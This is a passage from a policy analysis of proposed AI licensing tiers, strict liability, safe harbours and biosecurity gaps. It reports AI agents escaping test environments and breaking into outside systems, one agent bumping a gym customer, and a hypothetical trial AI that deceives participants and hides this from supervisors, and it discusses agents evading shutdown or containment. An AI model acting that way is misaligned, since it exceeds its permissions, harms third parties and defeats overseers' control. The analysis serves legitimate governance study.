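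Caputo and colleagues also recommend safety buffers, which would put a system whose estimated risk falls just below a threshold into the higher tier. The buffer should be wider where measurement is poor or the stakes are high. In the example of the 50 groups, a regulator who authorised one in 1,000 would have to refuse the licence until the developer narrowed the range.

Unlike the Institute's tiers, theirs sort systems by expected harm, so a developer can move a system to a lower tier by adding an effective safeguard. Under the Institute's scheme, the same safeguard would make the safety case easier to write but would not change the tier, because the system would be just as autonomous, general and intelligent.

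Neither the Institute nor Aguirre defines "major harm". The House draft has a usable definition of catastrophic risk, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as a model helping with weapons or evading control. But it treats the risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Caputo and colleagues advise against weighing risks against benefits for now, because the benefits are even harder to measure than the risks.

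How well a developer could meet the RT-2 requirement today therefore depends on the system. A robotaxi company can count injuries per million miles. The developer of a passive expert model could give a rough figure for cyberattacks and a much rougher one for biological weapons. For a clumsy general agent, where loss of control matters more, a regulator would have to accept scenarios instead of a number, or refuse the licence.

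### Proving things about a neural network

Formal verification shows that a program has a stated property for every input its designers allow, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Researchers have verified some small neural networks, the best known of which are prototypes for avoiding aircraft collisions, with 300 neurons each. A solver proved, for example, that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Researchers have also proved that certain image classifiers give the same answer when every pixel changes slightly. Nobody has published a proof that a large language model will never resist being turned off.

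This gap exists even though AI systems can now prove difficult theorems, partly because a proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved. Mathematicians can usually write a theorem exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of "resisting being turned off" that covers every method, such as persuading an operator to wait or hiding a copy on another computer. A proof would not cover any method the definition leaves out.

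Theorems are also about objects that people defined, whose structure a proof can use. The numbers in a trained network have no known organising principle, so a solver often has to split the problem into cases. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons, each either on or off for a given input, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. The solver can rule out most of them in groups, but the work can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons for each token.

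The property may also be false, in which case a faster solver would not help prove it. Users keep finding prompts that get past the guardrails of leading models, so even a perfect solver would probably return a counterexample to the claim that a model resists malicious use.

Better proof software could help sooner with the programs around a model. A developer could write a short program that blocks any agent command that would reach a computer outside an approved list, then prove that the program works. The proof wouldn't cover a security flaw in an approved computer or the agent persuading an employee to extend the list. Under Aguirre's version, the developer could use the proof for one step in a safety case and measured failure rates for the others.

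Even this is ahead of current practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. If Astra in a scaffold is in RT-3, a strict regulator would have to refuse it a licence. Aguirre might welcome that, since he hopes companies will hold back from full AGI until they can control it. But legislators should understand that a strict RT-3 requirement would currently amount to a ban on the leading agents.

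### Models that cause harm before release

In the summer of 2026, AI systems broke into outside organisations' computers while developers were still testing the systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations.

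Most of the scheme's requirements would come too late to prevent this. At RT-2 the developer only has to register before training, which gives the authority a record of the model but no say in how the developer tests it. The safety case and audits come before deployment, but after testing is over. An authority would have to approve a safety and security plan in advance only at RT-3, and a competent reviewer would have asked how the developer meant to keep its agents away from the internet.

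RT-3 requires approval before training, but nobody knows for certain which properties a model will have until after training. If a company registers a model as RT-2 and the model turns out to be strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, the company can no longer get that approval in time.

To get round this, Caputo and colleagues suggest that a developer predict a model's abilities from its planned computation, data and design, and assign it a provisional tier before training starts. The developer would check the tier at intervals during pretraining, after pretraining, after further training, and after release if the model or the threats change. If the forecast can't rule out RT-3, the developer should need an approved plan from the start, in line with the burden of proof elsewhere in the scheme.

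OpenAI's own policy is stricter than RT-2 about timing. The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, whether or not the company plans to release it. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra is OpenAI's first model at that level, which it reached for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If a regulator placed Astra in RT-2, the scheme would require less of OpenAI during testing than OpenAI requires of itself.

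OpenAI has since stopped giving frontier models internet access during training, Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets separate safeguards for research, staff use and release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The process includes safety cases, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

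The tiers could use this structure. An RT-2 developer would have to show that the model can't reach outside computers, once before testing and again before staff use the model in their work. This would take much less work than a full safety case, and reviewers could check much of it by trying to break out of the test environment.

### Who gives permission

Under the scheme, the national authority with jurisdiction over the developer would register RT-2 models and approve RT-3 plans before training. Authorities in each place where people can use the system would decide on deployment. An international agency would oversee the compute cap.

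As with medicines, which need approval in each market, this split lets a country refuse a system that another accepts. It works less well for models that anyone can download, because one approval makes the model available everywhere. If 20 authorities review such a model independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Aguirre suggests that international agencies might eventually review safety cases, which would make more sense for these models than 20 separate decisions.

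Authority over training has the opposite weakness, because only the developer's home regulator would have a say in the plan, even though an agent that escapes during a test can attack a computer in any country. If that regulator were lenient, other governments could refuse deployment later but could not affect the testing.

Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies mostly decide this now, but Caputo and colleagues argue that governments should, after public deliberation. They add that companies would face the strongest pressure to cut corners on their most capable systems, which also carry the most risk.

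### Current law and other proposals

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to train or release a model, so the powers mostly serve to deter.

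The summer's incidents were the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). The Commission's AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and asked both for more information. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, and some argue that its research exemption covers such tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A tier law would need to state explicitly that its training requirements cover research and testing.

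The House draft would license auditors instead of models. Its heaviest duties would fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each would have to publish a safety framework that also covers models it uses only internally, hire a licensed auditor to assess the company twice a year, and report any loss of control within 15 days. The draft would therefore have brought the summer's incidents to a regulator's attention, but only after they happened. Developers would choose their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient, but the government would have to revoke the licence of any auditor whose approved models turned out not to be safe enough.

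Other American proposals from June 2026 differ mainly in whether the government could stop a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) finds that under OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, a government centre would have to evaluate each frontier model but could not block its release. If the centre missed its deadline, the company could release the model. Anthropic proposed a system like the one for aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

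| Regime | Check before release | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers RT-2 and RT-3 | Safety case, approved by the authorities | The authority in each country, for that country |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation, if the Commission chooses | The Commission, for the EU market |
| House draft | A risk report that the developer publishes | Only the developer, though courts could order compliance |
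| White House order | Voluntary clearance | Only the developer |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Compulsory government evaluation | Only the developer |
| Anthropic's proposal | Government testing | The government |

Anthropic's proposal is the closest to the tiers. Khan's main objection to OpenAI's blueprint also applies to the tiers, since there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and a regulator can't enforce a limit on something it can't measure. Khan warns that if a federal law replaced state rules before those methods existed, there would be no working rules for a time. A legislator who adopted the tiers could avoid this by starting with registration, audits and containment during testing, which are feasible now, and keeping existing laws in force until the numerical requirements are ready.

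Company policy alone can't fill that period. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject them, with oversight from a board committee. So the people who decide whether the evidence is good enough work for the company that wants to release the model or sit on its board. A licensing authority would make that decision instead, but it would need staff who understand the models as well as the developers do.

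## Assigning liability and safe harbours

Staffing a licensing authority could take years, so in *Keep the Future Human* Aguirre proposes tightening the liability rules in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute's February 2025 paper sets out the tiers but includes no liability rule.

### Who pays when an agent does harm

An Australian user's AI agent allegedly broke into a gym's reservation system and removed another customer from a full fitness class to make room for the user, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Suppose, in a more costly case, that a staffing firm builds a scheduling agent on a laboratory's model, and the agent breaks into a clinic's computers to look for free appointments. It corrupts the patient records, and the clinic loses $2 million.

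Under fault-based liability, the ordinary American rule for accidents, the clinic has to prove that somebody was careless, for example that the laboratory skipped a test a careful laboratory would have run, or that the firm gave the agent permissions it didn't need. If both took reasonable care, the clinic bears the loss. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explain in Lawfare that courts often treat breaking a safety law, or ignoring industry standards, as strong evidence of carelessness. This helps the clinic less where the industry has few settled standards.

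Under strict liability, the clinic only has to show that the agent caused the loss. American law already applies this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

If both companies were liable, joint and several liability would let the clinic collect the whole $2 million from either one. If a court held the laboratory 70 per cent responsible and the firm 30 per cent, the laboratory could pay the clinic in full and claim $600,000 from the firm. If the firm had gone bankrupt, the laboratory would absorb the firm's share, and the clinic would still be paid in full.

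### The rule for systems strong in all three properties

Aguirre proposes that legislators declare it "abnormally dangerous", a legal category that includes blasting, to create or operate a system that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Strict, joint and several liability would then apply by default to any harm from the model or its outputs.

Aguirre would make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, because lawsuits take years and usually end in sums too small to matter much to these companies. Judges could also order a company to stop training or running a system that endangers the public. They could do this before anyone is hurt, so it is the only part of the liability plan that could stop a disaster directly. Aguirre leaves legislators to define when such an order is justified.

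The rule covers training as well as use, so unlike most of the licensing requirements, it could have applied to the break-ins of summer 2026 if the models involved were strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence.

### Five safe harbours

A developer returns to fault-based liability by qualifying for any one of five safe harbours:

| Safe harbour | What the developer has to show | Likely example |
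|---|---|---|
| Low compute | Credible estimates of training compute and top inference rate, both below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps | A small language model |
| Weak | The system is roughly below human expert level at the tasks it is intended for | A limited personal assistant |
| Narrow | It has a fixed, quite limited set of tasks that it was designed and trained for | A driverless car |
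| Passive | It can do very little without direct human involvement and control, even after modest modification | An expert chatbot that users cannot extend |
| Controllable | It is provably safe, or a risk analysis finds negligible expected harm | No leading agent yet |

For every safe harbour except low compute, the developer would write a safety case, and a government agency or an auditor accredited by one would approve it. Groups of companies, working with nonprofits and agencies, would write the standards that define the terms. Companies would therefore help define "weak", and they would benefit from a broad definition.

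The safe harbour for weak systems uses a different test of intelligence from the tiers. The tiers' test covers the tasks a system does best, while the harbour's covers the tasks it is intended for. A company could market a model for writing poetry, show that poets write better, and claim the harbour even though the same model matches professional chemists at chemistry. A legislator could close this gap by using the tiers' wording for the harbour too.

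The compute harbour could also protect developers of highly capable agents. An agent that matches professionals after 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training is in RT-3, the tier with the strictest licence, but it could be below the harbour's threshold. A victim would then still have to prove carelessness. Better algorithms will make such agents more common unless the threshold falls.

It is also unclear who bears the burden of proof if a developer never applies for a harbour. Aguirre wants developers to bear it, but the rule applies only to systems strong in all three properties. In the clinic's lawsuit, the laboratory could argue that the clinic must first prove that the agent is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. That would take testing that is hard even for a regulator. A simple fix would be to presume that any general model above the compute threshold is strong in all three properties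 until its developer shows otherwise.

### One switch instead of several steps

Licensing becomes stricter with each tier, but liability changes only once, when a system becomes strong in all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence. For example, AlphaFold in RT-1 and a closed expert chatbot in RT-2 need different evidence for a licence, but anyone harmed by either would have to prove fault.

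Suppose a system causes ten incidents a year, each costing $5 million, and victims can prove carelessness in two of them. Its developer would pay $10 million a year in RT-2 and $50 million in RT-3. A verdict on the third property is therefore worth $40 million a year to the developer, on top of the difference in licensing costs. A verdict that moved the system from RT-1 to RT-2 would not change the developer's liability.

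Developers of general models would probably contest the finding on autonomy most strongly, because autonomy is the easiest property to remove and its measurement is the most open to dispute.

### Taking autonomy out of a product

A hypothetical company sells an accounting agent whose model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is too much for the compute harbour. The agent reads invoices, decides which to pay and sends the money. Customers buy it because it is expert and handles almost any office task, so the company will not give up intelligence or generality, and only the passive harbour is realistic.

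The company first removes the payment tool and has a clerk approve every payment. But it also sells access to the model through an API, and a customer could use an ordinary scaffold to restore the old behaviour in an afternoon. The agency considers that a modest modification and rejects the application.

The company then closes the interface and sells only the finished product. It also retrains the model to plan only a few steps ahead, one of Aguirre's suggestions for keeping a capable system passive. Testers spend two weeks trying to turn the product into an agent, but it still completes only short jobs. The agency approves the safety case. If the software now recommends paying a fraudulent invoice and the clerk agrees, anyone who loses money has to prove that someone was careless.

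Whether this is worth doing depends on how much the company expects to pay in claims. Suppose the autonomous version earns $400 million a year before claims and the passive version earns $300 million, with $20 million in claims under fault-based liability:

| Expected claims against the autonomous version under strict liability | Autonomous version earns | Passive version earns | Company's choice |
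|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $250 million | $280 million | Passive |
| $80 million | $320 million | $280 million | Autonomous |

In the second case, the company keeps the system autonomous and pays for the harm it causes. An economist might accept that if the expected claims reflect the real risk, because the autonomy is then worth more to customers than the damage costs.

The passive version may not stay passive, because customers will ask for a button that approves every payment at once. Even without one, some clerks will approve 400 payments a day without reading them, though Aguirre's definition requires "direct human involvement and control". Adding such a button should suspend the safe harbour until the agency has reviewed the software again, and the company should have to report how often clerks reject a payment. If they almost never do, either the software is very accurate or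 the clerks aren't checking.

### Whether the label fits American law

Courts can already call an activity abnormally dangerous without a new statute. Many weigh six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute. For the leading AI agents, they point in different directions:

| Factor | How it applies |
|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Partly met: agents have broken into real systems, but most uses do no harm |
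| Harm is likely to be great | Met if a model can help with weapons or attacks on infrastructure, doubtful for an accounting agent |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Largely met, because nobody knows how to make very capable agents reliably controllable |
| The activity is uncommon | Met for training frontier models, not for using them |
| It is in the wrong place | Hardly applies to software |
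| Its danger outweighs its value to the community | Probably not met in the eyes of most judges |

The American Law Institute's newer restatement has a simpler test. It applies strict liability when an activity is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even if everyone takes reasonable care. The clinic's loss of data might not count as physical harm. A judge could also easily decide that chatbots are common. The restatement treats power lines and gas mains as common because they reach nearly every home, even though only utilities run them.

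*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that courts could still put the training and deployment of systems with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties" in this category. Those systems are only a subset of AI, close to the group Aguirre has in mind. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. His prediction seems the better one, given the last factor. Victims would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks this can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

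Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who must pay for harm caused by a rogue agent or how careful its developer has to be. By August 2026, OpenAI alone faced about a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and other harm allegedly linked to ChatGPT.

### Weil and his critics

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the fullest case for strict liability. He argues that training and deploying frontier models creates risks for people who have no say in them, and that making developers pay for the harm gives them a reason to reduce it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) adds that strict liability is easier to apply than negligence, because courts need not decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. Strict liability also rewards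 research into new safety methods, because under negligence a developer need only follow established practice, which cannot yet make a very capable system safe.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung would give liability the smaller role of filling gaps until regulators have proper rules. They worry that strict liability would discourage innovation, since developers would pay for the harm AI does without collecting all of its benefits. Weil replies that governments can subsidise the benefits directly. This is sound in principle, but a legislature would have to pass the subsidies as well as the liability rule.

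*Rethinking Robot Liability* (Henderson, 2026) argues against applying strict liability to all AI, because an AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks and because negligence and product liability have been adequate for new technologies before. It recommends tailored legislation for activities that could be catastrophic. This is a strong argument against a blanket rule, but Aguirre's rule applies only to systems with strong autonomy, generality and intelligence, so it is closer to such legislation.

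Henderson's other objection does apply to Aguirre. Henderson argues that no theory of tort law can justify one standard for harm by AI and another for the same harm by people. If a human contractor had broken into the clinic's computers, the contractor's employer would not face the strict liability that applies to dynamite. The best reply is that strict liability covers activities whose risks remain after reasonable care, and a company can vet and supervise a contractor far better than it can yet vet an AI agent. That reply weakens as methods of control improve, and the same improvements would start to make the controllable harbour usable.

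### The Institute's own bill

In July 2026 the Institute drafted a bill for state legislatures that would declare frontier development abnormally dangerous, so no court would have to weigh the six factors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, differs from Aguirre's rule in most other respects:

| | Aguirre's rule | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
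| Systems | Strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence | General models able to cause catastrophic harm, from developers that have trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Harm | Any | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Who pays | Those who create or operate the system, though apparently not end users | Frontier developers only |
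| Safe harbours | Five | None |

Under the bill, "general" means only that a model can work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning. The bill does not test for autonomy, so the accounting company would gain nothing from making its product passive. But the clinic could not use the ARCH Act, because a loss of $2 million is far too small. A legislature could sensibly pass both rules, using Aguirre's for ordinary harm by autonomous agents and the Institute's for disasters caused by any frontier model.

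Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that a model acted on its own. Those who release model weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, would be liable for five years if any copy of the model, or any model derived from it, caused a reasonably foreseeable catastrophe.

### Harm larger than the company

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil considers this the central weakness of current law, because most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

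Suppose a company has $20 billion in assets, and its system has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than its $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $20 million a year. A safeguard that costs $40 million a year and halves the risk would save society $500 million a year but save the company only $10 million, so the company would not buy it.

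If the law required insurance for the first $100 billion of damage, the insurer would have to charge at least $100 million a year to cover its expected payout. The same safeguard would cut that premium by $50 million, so the company would buy it. But no one would cover the remaining $900 billion of damage, so the company would still lose money on a safeguard costing $200 million, even though society would benefit overall.

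Weil proposes insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. They would give a cautious insurer a say in whether a system is deployed, and the company would start paying for the risk at deployment rather than after a disaster. A developer that could not find an affordable policy, or enough capital to insure itself, could not deploy. For the most capable systems this might amount to a ban, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to price from. If the chance of a $100 billion loss could be ten times higher or lower than one in 1,000, a fair premium is anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion.

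Weil's main remedy is to make companies pay for near misses through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive a further $20 million in punitive damages.

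The punitive damages depend heavily on the jury's estimate of the risk. At 0.02 per cent they would be $200 million, and at 2 per cent they would be $20 billion. Even if the estimate is correct, the damages deter fully only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten did, the award would have to be ten times larger to deter as much. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and that a jury has more evidence because the system has already failed in a revealing way.

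Current law is also an obstacle. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are many times the compensation. This award would be 200 times the compensation. Weil accepts that the method does not work if disasters tend to happen without smaller failures first.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggest the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a possible model. It requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and caps their liability at a fixed amount, so the public bears any losses above the cap. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but not a very capable AI system, so AI developers should bear the extreme risk too. If the purpose is to deter, Weil is right, because a legal cap on liability recreates the gap in the $20 billion example.

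### Causes that are hard to trace

The clinic may find it hard to discover why the agent broke in. Strict liability spares it from proving that somebody made a mistake, and joint liability from dividing the blame, but it still has to prove that this agent, rather than some other program or person, did the damage. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out in Axios that a court can often infer fault from the event alone, as when a driverless car runs a red light. The inference is much weaker for a break-in, because a competent hacker leaves few signs of who or what did it. Complete logs of what agents do would help, and a developer that has to write a safety case has a reason to keep them.

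Some harms are too indirect for courts to assign liability. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes a model's weights, which helps foreign rivals catch up and pushes an American laboratory to rush a release. If that release does harm, no judge would hold the first company responsible, and Weil accepts that the risk might need direct regulation.

### Pressure on small developers

Joint liability usually protects small firms by making the richest party pay, but it can also ruin one. If the laboratory behind the scheduling agent were overseas and ignored the judgment, the clinic could collect the whole $2 million from the staffing firm.

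Aguirre's safe harbours protect small companies that train small models by requiring them only to report their computation. They give much less protection to a small company that builds an agent on a laboratory's large model. The agent's computation includes the training of that model, so a startup with five employees would be over the threshold. As the operator of an autonomous, general and expert system, it would face the same rule as the laboratory.

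Large developers may also use contracts to push the cost onto such firms. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives this as one reason for the ARCH Act, which would exempt unaffiliated deployers and void any contract that makes them cover a frontier developer's liability. Aguirre's rule would be fairer if it also banned such contracts. A complete exemption would go too far for ordinary harm, because the staffing firm decided what its agent could reach.

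### Weak deterrence in a race

A company that expects a six-month lead to be worth $5 billion will not give it up to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. Its leaders may also believe that a rival would cause the same disaster anyway. Compulsory insurance makes rushing more expensive, and personal liability makes executives responsible when their companies could not pay. Both depend on executives taking a distant lawsuit seriously, so Aguirre also wants judges to be able to order a halt.

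Foreign developers are harder to hold liable. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that it is practical. Liability, like many forms of regulation, would also lose most of its force if a government took over its country's leading laboratories.

For reasons like these, Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* that liability is "not the right mechanism" for protecting people from the large-scale dangers of a new technology. He sees its role as giving companies a reason to be careful until regulators with real powers are in place, as they are for aviation and medicines. Weil, by contrast, would make liability the centre of AI policy and use regulation to fill the gaps. Their disagreement matters most for the worst disasters, which could leave no working courts. Aguirre's argument is stronger there,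 but his plan has no insurance requirement, and adding Weil's would improve it.

Because compliance with licensing would later become a safe harbour too, anyone harmed by a licensed RT-3 system would again have to prove fault. Companies would have a strong reason to seek a licence, but victims would bear the losses from the regulator's mistakes. The ARCH Act contains no such exception.

### Where the law stands

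No American statute makes developers strictly liable in the way Aguirre proposes. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, S. 2937, in September 2025. It would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law for defective design, failure to warn or breach of warranty, and in some cases under strict liability, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. Deployers would be liable for unauthorised changes or misuse, but a court could dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes. The bill does not vary liability by how autonomous or general a system is. Congress had not enacted it by August 2026, when the main federal law specific to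 AI still concerned intimate images published without consent.

The break-ins of 2026 prompted more bills. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want developers and operators to face civil and criminal liability when agents hack, Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley described the plan as liability for reckless design and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, so the clinic might do better under existing law. At the same hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability and warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human culprits.

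In October, Representative Lori Trahan released the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties such as the clinic to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have discussed pairing a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its wording, an override could block state bills modelled on the ARCH Act. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules, though legal experts told Eastland that that law may be too weak to deal with agents.

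States are moving in opposite directions on AI liability. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that a New Jersey bill, A5607, would treat chatbots as consumer products and could make providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. It was in committee in November. In Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill to shield frontier developers from liability for catastrophes, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Its thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, are nearly those of the ARCH Act, so the two bills would treat almost the same disasters in opposite ways. The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*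 (2026).

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have kept fault-based liability but made fault easier to prove, partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive survived, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not prove carelessness. Courts can order disclosure of evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, including injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data.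 If the scheduling agent destroyed a patient's data, the patient might therefore have a claim, but the clinic would not.

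## Finding what the tiers leave out

Licensing and strict liability both depend on how many of autonomy, generality and intelligence a system has, so a dangerous system with a low count gets light treatment under both. A regulator can look for such systems with a short check:

1. List the harms that the law should prevent.
2. For each harm, describe the simplest AI system that could cause it or make it much more likely.
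3. Work out that system's tier, and compare its computation with the caps.
4. If the tier looks too lenient, find out whether the proposal leaves the harm out on purpose and whether another law covers it.
5. Choose a repair for whatever remains.

The most capable AI could cause almost any harm, so a regulator who started there would end up in RT-3 every time and find no gaps. Starting from the simplest system gives a different picture:

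| Harm | Simplest system that could cause it | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen | A tool that predicts how mutations change a virus | RT-1 |
| A weapon built by someone who lacked the knowledge | An expert chatbot without tools | RT-2 |
| Political manipulation | A small chatbot with instructions to persuade | RT-1 |
| Voice-cloning fraud | A small audio model | RT-0 or RT-1 |
| An attack on the wrong people | A drone that picks its own targets | RT-1 or RT-2 |
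| Mass redundancies | Office software whose output one clerk approves | RT-2 |
| An AI that escapes control | An expert general agent | RT-3 |

Only the last of these harms reaches the top tier, and it is the one that Aguirre mainly designed the scheme to prevent.

### Biological design tools

Biologists train AI models on protein structures, genetic sequences and similar data, then use them to predict or design molecules. Most of these tools are narrow and passive, so they can't rank above RT-1 however capable they are. Aguirre therefore makes an exception for expert virology systems.

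For RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the research organisation and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading tools for possible misuse. They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern. Several of those could, for example, predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. They rated another 15 "Amber", meaning each needed a closer look.

Under the March version of the tiers, an authority could still demand a safety case for such a tool, but nobody would have to register it before training, and its developer would face only fault-based liability.

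The compute caps don't help with biological models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, most of them from universities. Where developers reported training compute, it ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, so the largest reported run was a tenth of Aguirre's reporting threshold and a thousandth of the cap. Epoch also concludes that a lack of good data limits these models more than a lack of compute does, and that this may be even more true of the abilities that matter for misuse.

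That finding undermines the case for a lower compute threshold for biological models. The United States tried one in its 2023 executive order, which required reports on biological models above 10²³ FLOP until the order was rescinded. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded that threshold by a factor of six, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. AlphaFold used roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 500 times less than the threshold. A developer who trained a small model on the right virus data would not have had to report it.

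A trigger based on training data would fit the evidence better. In Epoch's database, 38 models used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences. A rule that put any tool trained on viruses that infect people one tier higher would apply to perhaps a few dozen developers instead of more than a thousand. It would need an official list of pathogens, and it would also cover vaccine research. Small university laboratories might not be able to afford a safety case, so the government would probably have to pay for some of them.

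Epoch found documented safeguards for only 3.2 per cent of the models, or 1.4 per cent excluding the leading language models. Some developers leave dangerous sequences out of the training data, but about 23 per cent of the models have open weights, and anyone can train those models on the missing data.

Other laws cover part of the problem at a later stage. A biological design harms no one until somebody makes it, and companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that recent American policy pays more attention to this screening, and that the Biological Weapons Convention has no way to verify compliance. Screening works for designs from any tool in any tier, but it covers only the suppliers that take part.

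General agents widen the gap. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes how a researcher can give a product such as Claude Code a goal and let it write the code that runs a biological tool. If a user connects a downloaded tool to a commercial agent, neither developer runs the combination, so neither would think to test it. Agent developers should therefore have to test their agents with common biological tools attached.

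### Advice that people carry out

A system counts as weak in autonomy if a person carries out each step, even when the person contributes little else. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concludes that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. A chatbot that did this would be in RT-2 with any other passive expert system, including one that had learned everything except biology.

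RT-2 does require a safety case for the risk of major harm, so this gap is narrower than the one for biological tools. But the tier doesn't specify which harm the regulator should test for. Tests of specific dangerous abilities would identify the harm, and AI companies already use them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the wording of the companies' thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar thresholds for known biological and chemical weapons, since both depend on whether a model gives significant help to people with some technical training.

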